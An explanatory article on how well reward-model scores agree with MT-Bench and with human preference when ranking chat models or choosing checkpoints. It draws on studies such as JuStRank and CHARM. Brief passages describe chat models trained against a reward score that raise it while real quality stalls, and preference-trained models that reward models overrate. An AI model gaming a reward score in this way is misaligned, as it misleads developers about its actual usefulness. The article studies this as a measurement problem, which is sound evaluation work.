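# Reward-model scores as a stand-in for MT-Bench: how far they agree and when the agreement fails

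## What a reward score and an MT-Bench score measure

Chat models answer open-ended requests, such as writing a travel article or explaining inflation in plain terms. Most of these requests have no single correct answer that a program could check, so developers judge chat models largely by which answers people prefer. Collecting human votes takes time and money, so two automatic substitutes have become common. A reward model, also called a preference model, is a neural network trained on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. It then gives any answer a single number, the reward score. MT-Bench is a test of 80 two-turn questions, in which an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare answers) grades each of the chat model's replies from 1 to 10.

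*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of one MT-Bench run at about $10 per model. That is a small cost for testing a finished model, but it adds up for a developer who wants to compare every saved copy of a model across many training runs, and it rules out grading every answer a model produces during training. A reward model is far cheaper because it reads an answer once and writes no text, so developers sometimes use the average reward score in place of MT-Bench. The reward score is then the proxy (the quantity measured) and MT-Bench is the target (the quantity it stands in for), though MT-Bench is itself a proxy for what people prefer.

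### From preference pairs to a score

Training data for a reward model consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair on a scale from "much better" through "slightly better", with no option for a tie. Raw agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the tenth of tasks where even those three were far apart, and dropped another 22% of pairs because their average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, which exclude the comparisons that labellers disagreed on most, so a reward model trained on such data does not learn from those comparisons.

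The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

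To build the network, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its weights to reduce the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The pressure to widen a gap equals one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. It is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and under 0.02 at a gap of 4, so pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin teach it almost nothing more.

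### What the number leaves open

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the score of every answer to x therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. If a network scores two answers at 5 and 4 on one prompt, and two answers at −2 and −3 on another, it gives the higher-scored answer the same probability of being preferred in both cases. The higher scores on the first prompt don't show that its answers are better than the answers to the second. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the reward as a relative score for an output given its input.

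The same free term appears explicitly in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model itself on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the reward implied by a DPO model as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the model before training, and β is a constant. The term with Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels only when comparing answers to the same prompt.

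Average rewards are therefore comparable when two chat models answer the same prompts, because the prompt terms add the same amount to both averages and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. If the models answer different prompts, the terms remain in the difference. Two equally good models could then differ by 2 points only because one got the prompts with higher offsets, and putting that gap into the formula would wrongly give an 88% preference.

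Scores from different reward models are not comparable either, because the size of a gap depends on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues trained some of their models with a margin m, using the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m). They set m to 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly the labellers preferred the chosen answer. A model trained this way needs larger gaps between answers to reach the same loss, and the plain formula no longer converts its gaps into probabilities. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models that encode one organisation's policy on what to refuse cannot be compared with one another at all.

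Regression reward models are an exception. They learn from absolute ratings, so their raw output has a unit. Wang and colleagues trained one to predict a helpfulness rating between 0 and 4, so an output of 3 means a predicted rating of 3 whatever the prompt. It scored 93.0% at picking the better of two answers on the test set of Lambert and colleagues, about the same as the Bradley–Terry models that the team trained from scratch on matched data, which scored 91.5% to 92.7%.

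Even when the same reward model scores two models on the same prompts, the model with the higher average may win fewer comparisons. Suppose model A scores 0.2 higher than model B on nine prompts and 3 lower on a tenth. A wins nine of the ten comparisons, but its average is 0.12 lower.

### How MT-Bench arrives at a grade

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM knowledge, and humanities and social science. Every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A math question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), and its follow-up asks for an x at which f(x) = 0.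 Since f(2) is 0, a model that answers the first question correctly has already found a solution to the second.

The second turn therefore tests whether a model can work on its own earlier answer while following a new instruction. Both mistakes and strengths in the first answer can carry over to the second.

In the standard version, single-answer grading, the judge reads one model's answer and considers its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For the second turn, it gets the whole conversation and is told to focus on the second answer. When Zheng and colleagues split the turns into separate prompts, the judge had trouble finding the earlier reply. The MT-Bench score is the average of all 160 ratings, two for each of the 80 questions. With GPT-4 as judge in 2023, the untuned base model LLaMA-13B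 scored 2.61, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99.

MT-Bench also has a pairwise variant, in which the judge sees two models' answers side by side and names a winner or a tie. Because judges tend to favour one position, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when both runs agreed. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences than single grades do, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single grades need fewer judgments, but they drift more when the judge changes.

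A reward model's training data resemble the pairwise variant of MT-Bench, while the usual MT-Bench score comes from absolute grades. The two formats provide different information even when people do the rating. In the data of Wang and colleagues, labellers showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A reward model can therefore rank two answers that get the same grade on a coarse scale.

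The follow-up turn is a larger mismatch. Lambert and colleagues collected four established preference test sets, and only one of them, the helpfulness data from the AI company Anthropic, contains multi-turn conversations. The others contain summaries, forum answers and short exchanges. A reward model can score a second turn if the developer gives it the whole conversation as the prompt. But two chat models give different first answers, so their second answers are, strictly, answers to different prompts, and the prompt term c(x) may not cancel. One way to avoid this is to give all models the same history. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a newer benchmark for long conversations, does so in two of its six modes. In the other four, each model continues from its own earlier replies, as in MT-Bench.

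### MT-Bench in 2026

Researchers still use MT-Bench, particularly in papers on training and prompting methods, but no longer all in the same way. *DEFT* (2026) uses reward scores to measure how well a training method aligns a model, and MT-Bench to check whether the model kept its general ability. Its MT-Bench judge is GPT-4, and it averages three rounds of grading because GPT-4's grades vary from run to run. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B, an open model, as judge. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses an adapted judge prompt. Because of these differences, MT-Bench scores from these papers are not directly comparable.

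By 2024, strong models had similar MT-Bench scores. Li and colleagues took 20 leading models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote blind between two models' answers, and counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, or about 43 of 190. Arena-Hard-Auto, their own test of 500 harder prompts, separated 87.4% but has no multi-turn conversations.

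The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), in which five models answered MT-Bench ten times and the same five models graded all the answers.

| Model | Mean over five judges | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.02 | 9.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 7.91 | 9.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 7.91 | 9.62 |
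| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 6.90 | 8.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 5.99 | 8.39 |

Whether strong models have reached the top of the scale depends on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash scores the top three models close to 10, while other judges give them 8 or 9, still close together. The top three models' panel means span only 0.14 points, but each model's score varies across judges with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Much of that variation raises or lowers all models together, which would not change the ranking, but the rest is enough to change which model comes first. Three different models rank first across the five judges, and when Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew a single judge at random, the top model differed from the model with the highest panel mean in 51% of draws.

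*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when the spread among its best models falls within the uncertainty of the measurement. By that standard, MT-Bench is nearly saturated for ranking the strongest models, however far their scores are from 10. It can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one, as the bottom two rows show, which is probably why researchers still use it for smaller models. Saturation also limits comparisons with reward scores, because a reward model's failure to reproduce MT-Bench's order among the top three may be due to the uncertainty in MT-Bench's own scores.

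### Four uses of a reward score

Whether a reward score can stand in for MT-Bench depends on what the developer wants to do with it.

When a developer ranks different chat models, such as models from several companies, each score is an average over many prompts and the models often differ widely in quality. Errors on single answers can therefore cancel out. Errors that depend on a model's style remain in its average because they affect every answer from that model.

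Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, is harder. Successive checkpoints differ less in style than separate models do, but they also differ very little in quality. Li and colleagues say separability matters most in this case. A test that cannot tell apart four-fifths of the pairs among 20 different models will have trouble telling apart two checkpoints of the same model.

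In best-of-n sampling, the chat model draws n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. This only requires comparing answers to the same prompt, which is what Bradley–Terry training fits. The result depends on whether the reward model picks out the better answer, and averages over prompts don't matter. However, the answer with the highest score tends to be one that the reward model overrates.

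The most demanding use of a reward score is as a training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the chat model to raise its reward score, so the model's answers change in response to the score. Gehrmann connects this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the reward score agrees with MT-Bench before training, that is weak evidence that they will agree afterwards, because the trained model writes kinds of answers that neither measure had graded before. Past some point in training, the reward score can rise while the MT-Bench score stalls or falls.

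### The chain from reward score to usefulness

A developer who uses reward scores in place of MT-Bench usually wants to know how useful the model is. Using the reward score for this assumes that it predicts the MT-Bench score, that the MT-Bench score predicts human preference, and that human preference indicates usefulness. Studies report the strength of such links with three statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

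How closely two benchmarks seem to agree depends on the statistic. For Li and colleagues' 20 models, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena have a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.64. If there are no ties, the Kendall correlation means that the two benchmarks put 82% of pairs of models in the same order and about 34 of the 190 pairs in opposite orders. This makes it the more useful statistic for choosing between two particular models.

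Reward scores may correlate only weakly with human votes even if both correlate strongly with MT-Bench. If reward scores correlated at 0.9 with MT-Bench, and MT-Bench at 0.9 with human votes on the same models, the correlation between reward scores and human votes could be as low as 0.62. (For correlations a and b, the lower limit is ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).) If both correlations were 0.7, the limit would be just below zero. Agreement on individual pairs of answers is limited in a similar way. If a reward model and a judge agree on 85% of pairs, and the judge and people agree on 85%, the reward model and people may agree on anything from 70% to 100%, depending on how many of the disagreements with the judge fall on the same pairs.

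Reward models often learn directly from human labels, so when a reward model disagrees with the MT-Bench judge, the reward model can be the one that matches human preferences. The two can also agree because both overrate the same things, such as long answers, and in that case their agreement is not evidence that either matches human preferences.

The link between MT-Bench scores and human preference has the best support. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of votes, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the link is weakest when a developer compares checkpoints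 of similar quality.

There is less evidence that preference tracks usefulness, and some evidence that it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues concede that MT-Bench largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score. Their training experiments also show that this score can miss differences in knowledge. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. A second version, which they trained on more than 70 times as much text, scored about the same on MT-Bench (6.00) but answered 47.1% of the MMLU questions correctly.

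## Agreement on single answers and agreement on whole models

Two measures agree on single answers if, given two answers to a prompt, they usually score the same one higher. They agree on whole models if their average scores over many prompts rank the models in the same order. A reward model can have either kind of agreement without the other, because a ranking depends on both how many errors there are and which models benefit from them.

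### How errors cancel or add up

Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts and model B on the other 40%, and a reward model picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The reward model scores A higher on 70% of the prompts that A wins and, by mistake, on 30% of the prompts that B wins. A therefore scores higher on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, or 54%, of all prompts. The errors reduce A's lead from 20 percentage points to 8, but A still ranks first.

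The developer is more likely to see that lead with more prompts. A wins more than half of the comparisons about 96% of the time with 500 prompts, but only about 76% of the time with 80, the number of questions in MT-Bench. As long as the errors fall evenly, any accuracy above 50% gives the right order with enough prompts, so a reward model that is mediocre at judging single answers can still be good at ranking models.

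Now suppose the reward model is right on 60% of A's wins and 85% of B's. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.70. But it scores A higher on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 42% of prompts, so it ranks B first. This mistake becomes more likely with more prompts, with B ranked first about 93% of the time with 80 prompts and almost always with 500.

A much smaller imbalance is enough to hide A's lead. At 70% overall accuracy, the two models tie when the reward model is right on 67% of A's wins and 75% of B's. This could happen if B writes in a style that the reward model overrates. Overall accuracy doesn't show the imbalance because it counts all errors the same, whichever model they favour.

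The example counts wins, but uneven errors distort average scores in the same way, however many prompts the developer adds.

### Reward models as rankers of chat models

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward models and LLM judges rank whole models. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 chat models to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard (Li and colleagues), producing about 1.5 million scores.

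Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each used with four different judging prompts. The language models graded the answer from 0 to 100 with one prompt and chose one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", with another. With the third, they judged whether the answer was good, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were used as the score. With the last, they compared the answer with one that an early version of GPT-4 gave to the same user prompt.

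The team turned each judge's scores into a ranking in several ways, including a simple average, a win rate against the other models and a Bradley–Terry fit. They compared each ranking with a human ranking, which they calculated from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts. Of the 63 models, 59 also appeared in the human ranking. The table shows the ten best judges, each with the prompt and ranking method that worked best for it.

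| Judge | Type | Kendall correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | LLM judge, five labels | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge, comparison | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | LLM judge, 0–100 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct | LLM judge, five labels | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge, 0–100 | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 0.80 |
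| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | LLM judge, 0–100 | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LLM judge, yes or no | 0.78 |

URM, the best reward model, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the human voters' ranking, within 0.01 of the best LLM judge. If there are no ties, this means that URM ranked 91% of pairs of models in the same order as the voters. The 59 models form 1,711 pairs, so URM's ranking differed from the voters' on about 154 of them, and the best LLM judge's ranking differed on about 145.

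The comparison slightly favours the LLM judges, because there were four prompts to choose from for each language model and none for a reward model. The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Averaged over the ten language models, the correlation was 0.75 for grades from 0 to 100, 0.74 for labels, 0.71 for comparisons and 0.68 for yes-or-no questions. The three reward models in the table therefore did better than a typical LLM judge, although they have only 8 billion parameters each. All three did best with a simple average, which is what developers usually calculate. The other five reward models did not reach the top ten, so the result depends on which reward model a developer picks.

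JuStRank compares judges with human votes, and its prompts are harder than MT-Bench's and have no second turns. The human voters also saw different prompts and answers from the ones the judges scored, and Gera and colleagues assume that the two sets of prompts are similar enough for the comparison. Their results therefore support the claim that average reward scores can rank models much as people do, but they do not show that those scores agree with MT-Bench.

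The results limit how far a reward model and an LLM judge could disagree on these models and prompts. The judges closest to MT-Bench's usual format grade single answers on a numerical scale. One of them, Llama-3.1-405B with grades from 0 to 100, ordered about 9.5% of pairs differently from people, and the reward model URM did so for about 9%. Depending on how many of those disagreements fall on the same pairs, the two would disagree with each other on 0.5% to 18.5% of pairs, so the Kendall correlation between them must lie between 0.63 and 0.99.

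### The same reward models on single answers

Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Judges that did better on RewardBench did not always rank models better. Uneven errors would explain this, but there are other possible reasons. The LLM judges used slightly different prompts in the two tests, and some newer reward models may fit RewardBench too closely because developers aim for high scores on it.

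One of the reward models in the table, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was later checked separately on single answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), a paper on preventing models from losing skills during training, used Skywork to measure chat quality. To check whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate 240 answers to 60 prompts, each from 1 to 5 for correctness and for following the instructions. They did not show it the reward scores or the names of the models.

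When the judge rated two answers to the same prompt differently, Skywork gave the higher score to the answer the judge rated higher 74.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 66.3% to 82.3%). The Spearman correlation between reward scores and ratings was 0.399 (interval 0.253 to 0.531).

The two figures measure different things, though the second looks much worse than the first. The correlation appears to cover all 240 answers together. If so, it also compares answers to different prompts, whose reward scores are not comparable, and this weakens the correlation even if the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt well. The 74.8% figure avoids this problem but excludes ties, which are probably the hardest pairs to separate. It is the more relevant figure for a developer who uses best-of-n sampling.

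LLM judges agree with one another somewhat more often. In *EvoRS* (2026), a study of reward systems for open-ended tasks, three recent language models ranked groups of answers without knowing their sources, and two models agreed on 84% of answer pairs on average. *MindTailor* (2026), which compares systems for emotional support, found that pairs of judges agreed 82% to 91% of the time when neither declared a tie, and 66% to 76% of the time with ties included. These studies used different prompts and answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Skywork is a less reliable substitute for an LLM judge than a second LLM judge is.

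In the August check, Skywork disagreed with the judge on about a quarter of untied answer pairs, but in JuStRank its ranking of 59 models differed from the human ranking on only about a tenth of model pairs. The first figure compares Skywork with a language model and the second with human votes, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging, but they are consistent with most errors cancelling. Because the August check combines all the answers into one figure, it can't show whether the disagreements favoured any particular model. It also used only 60 prompts and no human raters, so it is limited evidence about human preferences.

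How well scores agree with human ratings can depend heavily on the choice of reward model. In an earlier study, *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers were using ready-made reward models to evaluate their work without checking them. They compared scores from two reward models with human ratings of answers from Alpaca-7B, a chat model they had trained with RLHF. Scores from the older reward model, based on GPT-J, followed the human ratings poorly, while scores from Starling-34B followed them reasonably well.

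The two reward models also differed in accuracy on test pairs where GPT-4 had judged which answer was better. On the mixed test set, GPT-J was right on 66.5% of pairs and Starling-34B on 80.2%. On the harmlessness pairs, GPT-J was right on 45.3%, which is worse than guessing.

The comparison with human ratings provides only limited evidence about single answers. Liu and colleagues split each test set into five parts and plotted each part's average reward score against its average human rating. Averaging hides errors on individual answers, and the parts contain different prompts, which can affect the scores. All the answers came from one chat model, so the plots don't show whether either reward model would rank different chat models correctly.

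A second experiment in the same paper compares models. Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B four times, each time with a different reward model, and then used the reward model Starling-34B to score the four models' answers. GPT-4 and human raters separately compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Reward model used for training | Average Starling-34B score | GPT-4 verdicts: wins / losses | Human verdicts: wins / losses |
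|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −8.5 | 56% / 33% | 51% / 25% |
| Ziya-7B | −8.2 | 62% / 30% | 58% / 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −7.7 | 78% / 22% | 80% / 8% |
| Starling-7B | −7.5 | 79% / 16% | 80% / 2% |

All three measures rank the models in the same order if losses break the tie in human wins. A developer would hope for this agreement, but four models are very few. Starling-34B belongs to the same family as the reward model behind the winning entry and may have scored that entry higher for that reason, but the human judges also ranked it first.

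Each of the four reward models scored its own training run, and comparing those scores would have misled a developer because different reward models have no common scale. The run with Beaver-7B had the highest average reward but produced the worst model, while the run with Starling-7B had the lowest average reward and produced the best.

### Models that reward models overrate

In JuStRank, Gera and colleagues measure uneven errors directly. They define a judge's bias towards a model as the model's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate in human votes, averaged over its opponents. In the example with uneven errors, the reward model gives A a win rate of 42% instead of 60%, a bias of −18 points. The team had human win rates for 968 pairs of models, each with at least ten non-tied votes.

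Gera and colleagues first had to separate bias from a more general pattern, which they call decisiveness. For many judges, the stronger model won more often than in human votes. When people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, for example, the win rate from Llama-3.1-405B's scores tended to exceed 90%. Evenly distributed errors would instead pull win rates towards 50%. They could not determine whether the difference comes from the voters, whose varied tastes make human win rates less extreme, or from judges that recognise strong models by superficial features.

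Decisiveness widens the gap between models without changing their order, so it does not harm a ranking. More decisive judges ranked models better, with a correlation of 0.55 between decisiveness and ranking quality. Judges with larger biases towards particular models, measured after correcting for decisiveness, ranked models worse, with a correlation of −0.56.

Many judges had the same biases. Most of them overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 came 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. If a reward model and an LLM judge both overrate Athene-70B, their scores for it agree with each other but not with the human votes.

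Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for such errors in reward models specifically. They had five reward models score answers to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, another chat test with an LLM judge, and compared the average scores with the models' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. An Elo rating summarises a model's wins and losses, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

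P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. For all five reward models, average scores rose strongly with Elo ratings, which fits JuStRank's results. But some chat models scored far higher than expected from their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it further trained on preference pairs, which sometimes outscored models with much higher Elo ratings.

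To measure the error, Zhu and colleagues calculated a second win rate from the reward scores by converting each score gap into a probability with the sigmoid function and averaging over prompts. Their mismatch degree is the absolute difference between this win rate and P, the win rate expected from Elo, divided by the larger of P and 1 − P. For Skywork, the mismatch between the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini was 0.639. If the human votes implied a 40% win rate for the SimPO model, the win rate calculated from Skywork's scores would be 78%.

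Skywork's mismatch was much smaller for other models against GPT-4o-mini: 0.155 for the original Gemma-2-9B-it, 0.088 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.032 for Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between the two Gemma versions suggests the further preference training, more than the underlying model, caused the overrating. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection. Many of the highest scores went to preference-trained models with around 7 billion parameters. The SimPO model also did unusually well on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, so the LLM judge there may make the same mistake.

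High accuracy on single answers did not prevent a large mismatch on a whole model. Of the five reward models, Skywork was the most accurate on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, at 88.8%, and had the largest mismatch on the SimPO model. The least accurate, BTRM-Qwen2-7b, was right on 58.1% of the pairs and had the smallest mismatch, 0.162. The team chose this pair of chat models because the mismatch was so large, so the result shows how badly an accurate reward model can err on a particular model, not that accurate reward models generally rank worse.

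CHARM corrects the error by treating it as a fixed bonus for one chat model. Zhu and colleagues found the constant that, when added to every reward score of the SimPO model, brought its win rate against GPT-4o-mini into line with the Elo ratings. They used the corrected scores to relabel answers to 20,000 prompts and trained the reward model further on the new labels. Skywork's mismatches fell, including for comparisons with two chat models not used in the correction. Training on the uncorrected labels brought almost no improvement on reward-model tests, so the improvement seems to come from the correction. However, finding the constant requires human ratings of the overrated model, and developers usually use reward scores because they don't have such ratings yet.

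The size of the error also depends on the prompts. Zhu and colleagues sorted their prompts into categories and found that the mismatch between the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.322 for maths and reasoning to 0.894 for factual questions. A reward model could therefore rank the same two models differently on two sets of prompts. Results from AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard may not apply to MT-Bench, which has a different mix of questions.

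Skywork can have a high correlation in JuStRank despite its large error on one model, because a correlation over many models gives little weight to any one of them. Suppose a reward model orders 59 models perfectly, except that it ranks the worst one first. This reverses 58 of the 1,711 pairs, but the Kendall correlation is still 0.93. With only eight models, the same mistake reverses 7 of 28 pairs and the correlation drops to 0.5.

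LLM judges show the same combination of high correlation and large individual errors. In *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess scientific connections, an LLM judge's average grades for 12 systems correlated with human grades at 0.958 (Pearson). Yet the judge gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, 2.25 out of 5 while people gave it 3.48, a gap large enough to seriously mislead a developer considering that system.

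### Closely matched models

Developers often choose between models of similar quality, and a correlation over 59 very different models provides little information about such choices. Only 280 of the 1,711 pairs in JuStRank consist of models within five places of each other in the ranking. If all of URM's roughly 154 disagreements with the human ranking fell among these 280 pairs, URM would order only 45% of them correctly. If the disagreements were spread evenly over all pairs, it would order 91% of the 280 correctly.

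The truth is probably between these extremes, with more disagreements between models that rank close together. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on single answers much less often when the two models were closely matched than when they were very unequal, and the same should hold for a reward model. Some disagreements between closely ranked models will also arise because the human ranking can't reliably separate them either.

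The earlier example shows how quickly the task gets harder. In the table, the reward model again picks the better answer 70% of the time. The first three columns after the true share assume that it is equally accurate on A's wins and B's wins. The last column shows how much more accurate it would have to be on B's wins than on A's to hide A's lead completely.

| Prompts on which A is truly better | Prompts on which A scores higher | Chance that A ranks first, 80 prompts | Chance that A ranks first, 500 prompts | Imbalance that hides A's lead |
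|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 76% | 96% | 8.3 points |
| 55% | 52% | 64% | 81% | 4.0 points |
| 52% | 50.8% | 56% | 64% | 1.6 points |

For the closest pair in the table, a ranking based on 80 prompts is barely better than guessing, and reaching the 96% certainty of the first row would take about 12,600. Reward scores take little enough compute to make that number practical, which is an advantage over MT-Bench's fixed 80 questions. But more prompts reduce only the random part of the error. An imbalance of 1.6 points would still hide A's lead, and the biases reported in JuStRank and CHARM suggest that imbalances of this size are common.

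Among the four models of Liu and colleagues, the two trained with Pythia-6.9B and Starling-7B were the closest, with equal shares of human wins. Their order under Starling-34B changed with the test set. On the mixed set, Starling-34B scored the Starling-7B model higher (−7.5 against −7.7), while on the helpfulness set it scored the Pythia-6.9B model higher (−7.2 against −7.5). The two weaker models ranked below this pair in the same order on both sets.

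The correlations do not show that reward models match human rankings better than MT-Bench does. MT-Bench had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 with Chatbot Arena in the comparison by Li and colleagues, while URM had 0.82 in JuStRank. But Li and colleagues used 20 leading models, which are harder to rank than JuStRank's 59 models of widely varying quality. A fair comparison would need both measures to rank the same closely matched models.

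A reward model's errors can favor one of two models even when they share an origin and might be expected to have similar styles. CHARM reports a Skywork mismatch of 0.582 for the SimPO model and Gemma-2-9B-it, from which it was trained. This is almost as large as the mismatch for the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini. Preference training had changed the answers in a way that raised their reward scores by far more than human votes justified.

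## Agreement across the checkpoints of one training run

Choosing the wrong checkpoint from a training run can leave a developer with a much worse model. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on example answers and saved 15 checkpoints, one after each pass through the data. The second checkpoint had the lowest loss on held-out data, but its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 16.5%. The researchers instead used an LLM judge to grade every checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts and picked the eleventh, which reached 29.77%.

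A reward model could evaluate the checkpoints of a training run far more cheaply than an LLM judge, if its scores rise and fall with MT-Bench scores during the run.

### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to report reward scores and MT-Bench scores for a series of checkpoints and calculate their correlation, though some teams probably had the data. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train a chat model to score higher on their own reward model. They trained for 64 steps, evaluated a checkpoint every 4 steps (16 in all) and used MT-Bench to help choose among them, but they published only the chosen model's MT-Bench score, 8.13.

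Other papers have part of what such a study needs. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) plots reward scores and judged win rates throughout PPO training, but gives MT-Bench scores for only one checkpoint per method. *HRLAIF* (2024), on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, plots rewards and helpfulness scores by training step, but its helpfulness test is not MT-Bench. *Cheems* (2025) uses MT-Bench, but to compare 26 reward models that each picked the best of 32 answers from the same chat model, whereas a developer comparing checkpoints keeps the reward model fixed and varies the chat model.

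The most useful evidence comes from *GOPO* (2026), which compares two reinforcement learning algorithms, GOPO and the widely used GRPO, trained with the same Skywork reward model. GOPO's average reward on held-out general chat prompts reached GRPO's final level at step 125, before the end of training. GPT-5 then compared answers from those two checkpoints, and GOPO's had a win rate of 0.53. In a second experiment, on summarising forum posts, the win rate was 0.50.

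An LLM judge therefore found checkpoints with the same reward about equally good. At equal numbers of steps, GOPO had higher rewards and usually won the comparison, so the judge could distinguish the runs. But the evidence is only two pairs of checkpoints, and each pair comes from two different runs. The result supports using reward scores to compare the progress of two runs, but it does not show that they can identify the best of several neighbouring checkpoints or that they track MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions.

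### How OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used reward scores

Developers were choosing models by reward score before MT-Bench existed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did so at OpenAI when they built InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Before RLHF, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers for 16 passes through the data. Validation loss, measured on held-out answers, began to rise after one pass, but further training raised both the reward score and human ratings. They therefore chose their final supervised models by reward score, which they found "more predictive of human preference results" than validation loss. They gave no correlation, and validation loss is a weak baseline, as the Mistral-7B example shows.

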